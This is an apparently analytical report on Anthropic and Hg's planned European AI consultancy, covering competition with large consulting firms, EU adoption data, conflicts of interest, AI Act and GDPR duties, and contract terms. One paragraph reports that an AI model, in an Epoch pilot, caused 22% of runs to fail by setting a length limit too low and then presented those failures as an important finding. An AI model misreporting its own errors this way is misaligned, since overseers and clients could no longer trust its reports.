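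"You can't think of them as the competitor," said Carole Streicher, who leads advice to private-equity clients at KPMG. She argued that the two sides have different strengths and do better by specialising, but Anthropic's move into consulting makes that argument less convincing.

Anthropic has a strong financial reason to treat its partners well. If KPMG paid an illustrative $20 a month for each of its people, Anthropic would receive about $66m a year. In the earlier invented example, Anthropic's share of the profit on 100 of the venture's projects was $4.5m. Annoying a customer like KPMG for the sake of consulting profits would be foolish, though the venture's clients would also pay to use Claude.

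### Whether there is enough work for everyone

Anthropic defends these ventures by saying that they add to what its partners do. In the statement announcing Ode, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that demand for Claude was outgrowing "any single delivery model". The large integrators would continue to serve the biggest companies, and Ode would serve mid-sized ones. Corfield told Fortune that he didn't think many partners were "overly concerned", but that some displacement was "likely inevitable", although he expected it to come more slowly than people think.

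The division by size fits Hg's own companies reasonably well. They average about 2,300 employees each, and few would buy a worldwide programme like those Accenture runs for large banks. The division is less clear outside Hg's portfolio. The October reports describe the European venture's clients by industry, as business-software companies and other white-collar firms, with no upper limit on size. A large insurer or a bank that already employs Accenture would fit that description. Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised publicly that the European venture will leave such clients to its partners.

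The argument is weakest for private equity. Besides adopting Claude, KPMG became Anthropic's preferred consulting partner for private equity. Its new service, KPMG Blaze, uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to modernise the IT systems of private-equity firms' portfolio companies. The European venture will also offer AI engineers to portfolio companies, including Hg's. Streicher declined to comment on how KPMG's role would fit with Ode, and the same question applies to the European venture.

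Demand also looks less overwhelming than it did in May. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and if clients wanted more help with AI than consultancies could provide, one might expect Accenture's bookings to beat forecasts. But the shortage could be limited to engineers who know how to build on a language model. A consultancy can have too few of them even if it has too many auditors and general advisers. In that case Rao would be right about the engineers, and the venture would compete with the large firms for staff before it competed with them for clients.

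The venture could also take work from the Big Four without bidding against them. Hg owns makers of tax and accounting software. If the venture's engineers built an agent that prepared routine tax returns, a company might buy it instead of paying an accounting firm to prepare them. The venture could also help smaller accountants, as Ode is doing at Citrin Cooperman. Grant Thornton, a smaller rival of the Big Four backed by the private-equity firm Cinven, is already introducing Claude, according to City AM's *‘Clients pay for expertise, not process’*. Such losses might eventually exceed the contracts the venture wins directly, but they would be very hard to trace back to it.

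### What the new companies have in their favour

In *Anthropic just weaponized the Palantir model* (May 2026), the analyst firm Horses for Sources argued that the danger to consultancies comes when a model maker gets close enough to the work to influence how clients do it. It said consultancies had "already lost the first round" if they were still debating whether this was a threat.

Engineers who have built a client's first AI tool know the client's data and which other jobs would be worth automating. They can start on a second tool sooner and at less cost than a firm that has to learn this from scratch. So the first project may be worth much more than its fee, and Hg can help the venture get many first projects.

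Owners are also pressing for results. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* (2026) cites a finding that 85% of buyers consider a company's AI-enabled finance capabilities when they value it. A private-equity firm that plans to sell a company in two years would want the work done quickly.

Lichtenberg also expected Ode to charge a fraction of what large consultancies do. That is plausible for a small team with low overheads, but there is little evidence for it. LogicGate paid Ode in the low millions for one agent, and there is no public quote from a large consultancy for the same job to compare it with.

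The venture is new, so it has no existing business to protect. If Accenture builds a tool that halves the work in one of its support contracts, it may have to accept a smaller contract. The venture would lose no revenue by building the same tool, and could offer it to Accenture's client.

Close contact with Anthropic may matter less than it appears. According to Forkast, Eddie Siegel, Ode's chief technologist, compares choosing a model to choosing a programming language, in that the choice matters but most of the effort goes into other things. If he is right, an independent firm with good engineers could do much the same work on Claude, and the venture's connection with Hg would be more valuable than its connection with Anthropic. The Hg connection helps much less with clients that Hg doesn't own.

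### What the established firms have in theirs

The large firms have far more people than Ode, which had about 100 engineers in August. KPMG works in 138 countries. Fernando Alvarez, Capgemini's chief strategy officer, said in March that OpenAI had roughly 70 forward-deployed engineers and Anthropic a similar number. The ventures have added more since then, but a single bank that wanted Claude in a dozen countries at once could still need all of Ode's engineers.

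Most of KPMG's people are not engineers, and many have yet to learn to use AI well. KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin studied more than 1.4 million interactions between KPMG staff and AI. Only 5% produced meaningful results, according to Rema Serafi, who runs KPMG's American tax business. She found this encouraging because it leaves so much room to improve. If 5% of the staff used AI that well, KPMG would have 13,800 such people, but they would not necessarily be able to build AI tools.

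Knowledge of the client's field is harder to copy than headcount. Alvarez said clients want to know, "do you have the domain expertise to understand my problem?" An engineer can connect Claude to a company's tax records in a few weeks, but someone with tax expertise still has to judge whether Spanish inspectors would accept its answer. The European venture could hire such experts or rely on the client's own. Many of its clients will be software companies that already know their field, so domain expertise will probably protect the Big Four better in tax advice than in software.

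Reputation also matters. ION Analytics argued in February that the Big Four and leading law firms lend credibility to financial deals, and that to get a very high valuation, Anthropic only needed people to believe Claude might replace these firms. A board that wants protection if a project goes wrong may still prefer a well-known firm.

Regulated work such as auditing helps the Big Four but also limits what they can sell to some clients. European rules forbid an auditor to design financial IT systems for a listed company that it audits. KPMG therefore has to turn down some AI work at its audit clients, which the venture could take, as could Accenture, which doesn't do audits.

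The large firms are also freer than the European venture to recommend different models. KPMG's agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, and the firm also works with Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Accenture has alliances with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The venture will build on Claude, according to the summary of HgCapital Trust's notice. A client that worries about depending on one supplier may prefer a firm that works with several, although a consultancy that has trained thousands of people on Claude also has a reason to recommend it.

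Besides competing, Capgemini has invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, so it will at least share in the profit if that company takes some of its clients. None of the Big Four appears to have a stake in a comparable venture.

All these advantages assume that companies will continue to need outside help. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called it "weird" for AI companies to build consulting arms. He argued that if their models are good enough to replace office workers, they should also be able to help companies install them. That would hurt both the European venture and the consultancies, since both charge for people who do this work. But the model makers are themselves hiring such people, which suggests that they don't expect this to happen very soon.

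### Shares, jobs and contracts

Investors had marked down the consultancies well before October. In the year to late June, Accenture lost more than 57% of its market value and Capgemini nearly 40% (Holloway, 2026, *Consulting Firms Face AI Threat as Shares Slide Up to 57%*). A broader fear of AI and slow growth in ordinary consulting are more likely causes than the new AI ventures. Nobody had reported the European venture yet, so it cannot have caused the fall. Ode and the OpenAI Deployment Company had been publicly known for less than two months, so they can explain only part of it.

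Accenture's shares were down more than 4% by the afternoon of 23 October, the day of the *Financial Times* report, according to Ward-Brennan. That is a large fall to attribute only to one small company with offices in two cities. Investors may have taken the news as a sign that Anthropic would back more consultancies, or they may have sold for another reason. Comparing Accenture's fall with the moves in Capgemini's shares and the wider market that day would help to separate these explanations.

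The job cuts are even weaker evidence about the venture. KPMG announced in March that it wanted to cut 600 jobs in the UK, including about 440 assistant managers in audit, where the venture won't compete, and around 120 people in advisory work. City AM blamed cuts across the industry on a weak economy and a harsher market as well as AI. Grant Thornton plans a new programme for the trainees it takes on in 2027.

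Lost contracts would be better evidence, but no client appears to have said publicly that it dropped Accenture or one of the Big Four for Ode or the OpenAI Deployment Company, and consultancies seldom announce the bids they lose. Some of Ode's clients may never have considered a large consultancy. A software company the size of LogicGate would probably otherwise have used its own engineers or waited.

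## What European clients could gain and what they would risk

Anthropic and Hg are betting that many European companies have tried AI but lack the engineers to use it daily. If so, a client of the European venture could get a working tool months sooner than it would alone, and its staff might learn enough to build the next one. Official surveys partly support this, since most businesses that have considered AI and held back lack expertise. But those businesses are a small minority, and most businesses without AI have never considered it.

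### What holds companies back

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has the broadest figures, which come from national surveys of businesses with at least ten employees. In 2025, 20% of these businesses used AI, up from 8% in 2021, according to Statistik Austria (2026). The share was 42% in Denmark, 26% in Germany and 5% in Romania.

Of the businesses that did not use AI, 86% had never considered it. Among the rest, the most common reason was lack of expertise, cited by only 10% of all non-users. A much higher figure of 70% is also in circulation, but it is the share among non-users that had considered AI, who are only 11.1% of all businesses, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. In that group, 54% cited legal uncertainty and 53% data protection, while 18% thought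 AI would not be useful.

On these figures, just under 8% of all businesses had considered AI but lacked the expertise for it. That is still a large market, with about two such businesses for every five that already use AI. The shortage may be worse among mid-sized companies. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives figures of 10.5% for EU companies with 50 to 249 employees and 14.6% for German ones.

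However, Eurostat asks these questions only of businesses that don't use AI. A company with a single trial counts as a user, so Eurostat doesn't ask it why the trial went no further.

British figures suggest that many companies stop early in adopting AI. In June 2026 about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from 12% in September 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports that the average user had only 1.6 AI tools, though a company with one good tool that everyone uses would also have a low count. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of 1,320 micro and small businesses surveyed used AI regularly, but only 6% had made it part of daily work across the business.

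Other British surveys give very different figures, partly because they count different businesses and different kinds of use. The government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found that 41% of businesses that handle digital data used AI, as did 82% of large ones. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* found that only 16% of businesses used AI and that 51% saw it as irrelevant to their work, according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026).

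In Germany, 24% of workplaces used generative AI in 2025, up from 5% in 2023, according to a yearly survey of about 15,000 workplaces (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*). Most users relied on free tools. Zimmermann (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand*, likewise found that small and mid-sized companies mostly use simple applications, such as text generation. That leaves engineers plenty to improve. But workplaces that neither use AI nor plan to mainly cite a lack of suitable tasks, and cite missing knowledge less often, according to IAW (2026), a German research institute. An engineer might find uses that these workplaces have overlooked, or might confirm that there are few.

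### Why company projects fail or succeed

In a 2025 survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey, 62% said their companies were at least experimenting with AI agents, but only 23% said they were extending them more widely, according to MyBusinessFuture's *Business Trends 2026*. McKinsey also found that the companies gaining most from AI were nearly three times as likely as others to have redesigned how their people work. Only the client's managers can make such a change, though an engineer can propose it.

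MyBusinessFuture also cites a 2025 BCG study, based on a survey of about 1,250 executives, which classed 5% of companies as front-runners in AI and found that their revenue grew twice as fast. Well-run companies may be better at both growing and using AI, so the study can't show how much of the growth came from AI. Both firms also sell help with AI projects.

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 study by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tests the venture's premise more directly. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They reported that 95% of organisations had no measurable return from generative AI. Projects with an outside partner reached daily use 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those that companies built alone.

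This is encouraging for the venture, but the sample was small and the projects were not randomly assigned. Companies may hire outsiders for simpler jobs, or only once they have a budget and a manager in charge. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, so it has an interest in how companies adopt them.

The 95% figure is probably also too pessimistic. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees, and 52% of those using AI said it had contributed measurably to their success, according to AIDAQ's *Digitalisation of the Economy*. These managers were judging their own decisions, while the NANDA researchers looked for an effect on profit within a fairly short time.

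Together, the studies suggest that skilled engineers help but are rarely enough. Hg's companies have had access to Catalyst's engineers, but in June most were still short of Hg's target for AI sales.

### Whether better models will replace the engineers

A client might reasonably wonder whether to wait a year and let Claude do the installation itself. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested how close AI models are to doing its staff's jobs. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In November Hong (2026) published Epoch's results for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none reached the full standard on any task.

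*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An AI agent that made the same mistake while testing a client's new tool could reject a good tool or approve a bad one. The paper found that AI models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

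Other evidence is more favourable to the models. Mercor, which sells training data and tests to AI developers, reports in *APEX Benchmarks* that the best model completed 75.5% of a set of consulting, banking and legal tasks that take people several hours. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Anthropic's newest model almost matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he deliberately excluded dealing with other people, which takes up much of an embedded engineer's week.

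Better models will therefore probably shorten projects before they make the engineers unnecessary. Suppose a project takes 100 working days, half of them spent writing code. If a new model cuts coding time by four fifths, the project still takes 60 days, because someone has to interview staff, obtain access to records and decide which errors are acceptable. Epoch's experience suggests the change will come one task at a time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

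Waiting makes sense for a company whose problem is small and not urgent. A company that loses money every month on a slow process has more reason to start now, but it should avoid a long contract at today's prices.

### Advice from a company that Anthropic partly owns

Anthropic will own part of the venture and earn usage revenue from the tools it builds. Its engineers could recommend Claude where a competitor's model would be better or cheaper, even without being dishonest, because people who work with one model every day know its strengths and may not think to test another.

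A client can check the choice of model more easily than the amount of usage. If a tool reads 100,000 documents a month, at 10 cents each with a large Claude model or 2 cents with a small one, the large model would cost $96,000 a year more. A client without its own engineers might never learn that the small one was good enough. Sometimes a few lines of ordinary code would do the job for almost nothing.

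Anthropic acknowledged a similar conflict when it hired Accenture as its evaluator. Stanciuc noted that no standards yet existed for such evaluations, and there seem to be none for a consultancy set up by a model maker either.

The conflict of interest is at least obvious, and most clients will come to the venture because they already want Claude. They can also test its advice cheaply by running the same cases on two or three models and comparing errors and costs. Established consultancies have their own alliances and trained staff to consider, though they claim to be more neutral. The conflict would be more serious for a company that has not chosen a model and asks the venture to choose one.

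### The cost of changing models later

Most of an AI tool's code can stay the same when the model changes, but the instructions usually need rewriting and the client has to rerun all its test cases. For a single tool this might take an engineer 20 days, or about $30,000 at an illustrative $1,500 a day. If the client spends $240,000 a year on Claude and a competitor is a quarter cheaper, the client would recover the cost of switching in six months.

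Replacing Claude becomes much harder when a company has 20 tools that pass work to one another, since a small change in one can cause errors in the next. Tools that depend on Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Cowork, are also harder to move than those that only send text to a model and receive an answer. A software company's customers may also have approved its product with Claude inside and want to test the replacement themselves.

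Clients do at least have good alternatives to Claude. In October, a Claude model and an OpenAI model tied for first on Epoch's overall index, with a Google model close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart. A client that keeps its tools portable can use this competition to bargain with Anthropic even if it never leaves.

### Dependence on an American supplier

A European client would also depend on decisions in San Francisco and Washington. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese groups, wherever they operate. Few of the venture's clients will be in that position, but a change of terms can cut off a company that has done nothing wrong. The American government could restrict exports of the most capable models. American courts can order a company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt.

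According to valantic's *Digital Excellence Outlook 2026*, nine in ten companies that use a lot of AI have already acted to strengthen their digital sovereignty, meaning their control over the technology they depend on. Valantic is a consultancy that sells digital services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

For most clients the extra risk is modest, because they already keep their email and files with Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The sensible protection is a fallback to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, including on a European company's own servers. On cybersecurity tasks, the best of these models is about as good as the leading closed models were six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the gap is similar for office work, a client could keep drafting replies and reading invoices during a dispute, with somewhat more errors. It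 would have to set up and test the fallback beforehand.

### Who sees confidential data

Anthropic receives whatever text a tool sends to Claude, unless the client runs Claude through a cloud company that doesn't share the text with Anthropic. Clients tend to worry that Anthropic will train new models on this text. Anthropic's standard terms for business customers have ruled that out unless the customer agrees, and KPMG has obtained a similar assurance for its clients' data.

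What the engineers learn is harder to control. An engineer who spends three months inside a company reads contracts, hears which customers are unhappy and learns what the company plans to launch next year. The engineer will still remember this after the files are deleted at the end of the project.

Companies have accepted the same risk with auditors, lawyers and IT consultants for decades, and most of those advisers keep secrets because their business depends on it. A client can also limit what could leak by having engineers build most of a tool with invented or masked records, and work on the client's computers with access only to the systems they need.

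### When Hg owns a competitor

According to HgCapital Trust, Hg describes its holdings as "Europe's largest private software portfolio", so many of the software companies that the venture hopes to serve will compete with a company Hg owns. A consultancy's owner does not usually own its clients' competitors too.

A client that competes with a company Hg partly owns could risk its confidential plans reaching that company. This is an inference from the ownership, and no public source appears to have raised the problem or reported any misuse of information. Hg's funds, for example, own part of Nourish, which makes care software, and will own part of the venture. Hg's representatives could sit on both boards. HgCapital Trust said in August that its investment would support Nourish's product development, particularly in AI. If a competitor of Nourish hired the venture to build a tool for writing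 up care notes, the venture's engineers would learn what the tool was meant to do and when it would go on sale.

Information about the project could reach Nourish, Hg's company, without anyone intending it. A director might hear about it in a report to the venture's board. An engineer might finish at the competitor and start at Nourish the following month, with a good idea of which approaches had failed. The venture might also send its best people to Nourish first when engineers were scarce. And Hg might one day want to buy the competitor, and knowing its technical weaknesses would help Hg negotiate the price.

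Hg has good reasons to keep clients' plans from reaching competitors in its portfolio. The venture could lose most of its independent clients in the software industry after one credible accusation, and sharing the plans could also break EU competition law and trade-secret rules. Private-equity firms often own businesses that serve one another's competitors, and they separate the people and files involved. Still, a direct competitor of one of Hg's companies has less to gain from the venture than other clients, because it can buy similar engineering elsewhere without this risk.

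### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. One company can be both, and a client that commissions a tool from a consultancy may itself be the provider, rather than the consultancy.

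| Situation | Likely provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The venture supplies a tool under its own name | the venture | the client |
| The client commissions a tool and runs it internally as its own | the client | the client |
| A software company commissions a tool and sells it under its brand | the software company | its customers |
| The client turns a general office assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants | the client | the client |

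In all of these cases, Anthropic remains the provider of the underlying model and must give companies that build on Claude enough technical information to meet their own duties. Ode's clients own the software it builds for them. This is usually an advantage, but a similar arrangement in Europe could make the client the provider of that software.

The distinction between providers and deployers matters most for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, staff management, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can supervise it, and complete a formal assessment before it goes on sale. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell staff and their representatives before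 using such a system at work.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Most of the venture's work, such as drafting support replies, will probably not be high-risk. The danger is that clients will gradually change how they use a system. An assistant that answers questions about annual leave is fairly harmless, but if a manager starts using it to choose whom to promote, the client may take on the provider's duties without noticing.

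In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June and the amending regulation received its signatures on 8 July, according to AI Council at BCCI. It still had to appear in the Official Journal on 22 July, which is normally a formality. With that amendment, the timetable is:

- **2 February 2025:** bans on certain practices, and a duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use
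- **2 August 2025:** duties for makers of general-purpose models, including Anthropic
- **2 August 2026:** most remaining rules, including telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot
- **2 December 2027:** rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices

A recruitment tool that the venture starts building this winter could therefore be in use for most of 2027 before the high-risk rules apply. Designing it to meet those rules from the start would probably cost less than adding logs and documentation later. Fines for breaking most of these rules can reach €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a business with a turnover of €40m would risk a fine of at most €1.2m.

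The Act also covers British companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results for use there, such as a London software company with German customers.

### Personal data and works councils

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart already apply in full. Under both, a client that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller and carries the main responsibility. The venture would normally be a processor, which handles the data on the client's instructions, and Anthropic would be a further processor under it. The client needs a written contract with the venture and a legal basis for sending data to the United States. Before starting riskier uses, it must also assess how they could affect people. It usually has 72 hours to report a serious breach to the regulator.

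A software company is often a data processor for its customers. If it adds Claude to a payroll product, it generally has to tell them about the new supplier and give them a chance to object. Large customers may take months to agree, so the company should ask them before engineers start work.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its consent to introduce technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to most software that records who did what, which will usually include an AI tool with a proper log. The council can also bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. If the employer launches the tool without consent, a court may order it to stop. Involving the council at the trial stage is slower at first, but it avoids building a tool that the company isn't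 allowed to use.

### Contract terms that would reduce the risks

The venture has not published a standard contract, so its first clients may have some room to negotiate. The table lists terms worth asking for and the risk each would leave.

| Risk | Term to ask for | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Biased advice | disclosure of Anthropic's stake and of any bonus for Claude usage; a test against a cheaper Claude model and a competitor's | the venture may still design the test |
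| High running costs | a monthly spending limit and an estimate of usage before building starts | usage may grow for good reasons |
| Changing models | the client's ownership of code, instructions and test cases | the work of testing again |
| American supplier | advance notice before a model's withdrawal; a fallback and a yearly trial of it | the reach of American law |
| Confidential data | no training on the data; a list of people with access; deletion at the end | what engineers remember |
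| Competitors owned by Hg | no project information for Hg or its companies; a 12-month gap before the same engineers work for a named competitor | leaks are hard to prove |
| AI Act duties | a named provider for each tool; complete documentation at handover | a contract cannot remove legal duties |
| Disappointing results | short stages, a baseline before work begins and a right to stop after each stage | the client's own staff time |

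Some of these terms will cost the client money. The 12-month gap keeps engineers off other paying work, so the venture may charge for it or refuse it. Hg's directors will also expect some information about a business that Hg partly owns, but total sales and costs, without clients' names or project details, should be enough to supervise a consultancy.

A small client that can't get every term it wants should probably put ownership of the code and test cases first, so that another firm can take over if the advice is poor or the price rises. A direct competitor of one of Hg's companies should put the limits on information and staff first, and hire someone else if the venture won't agree to them.
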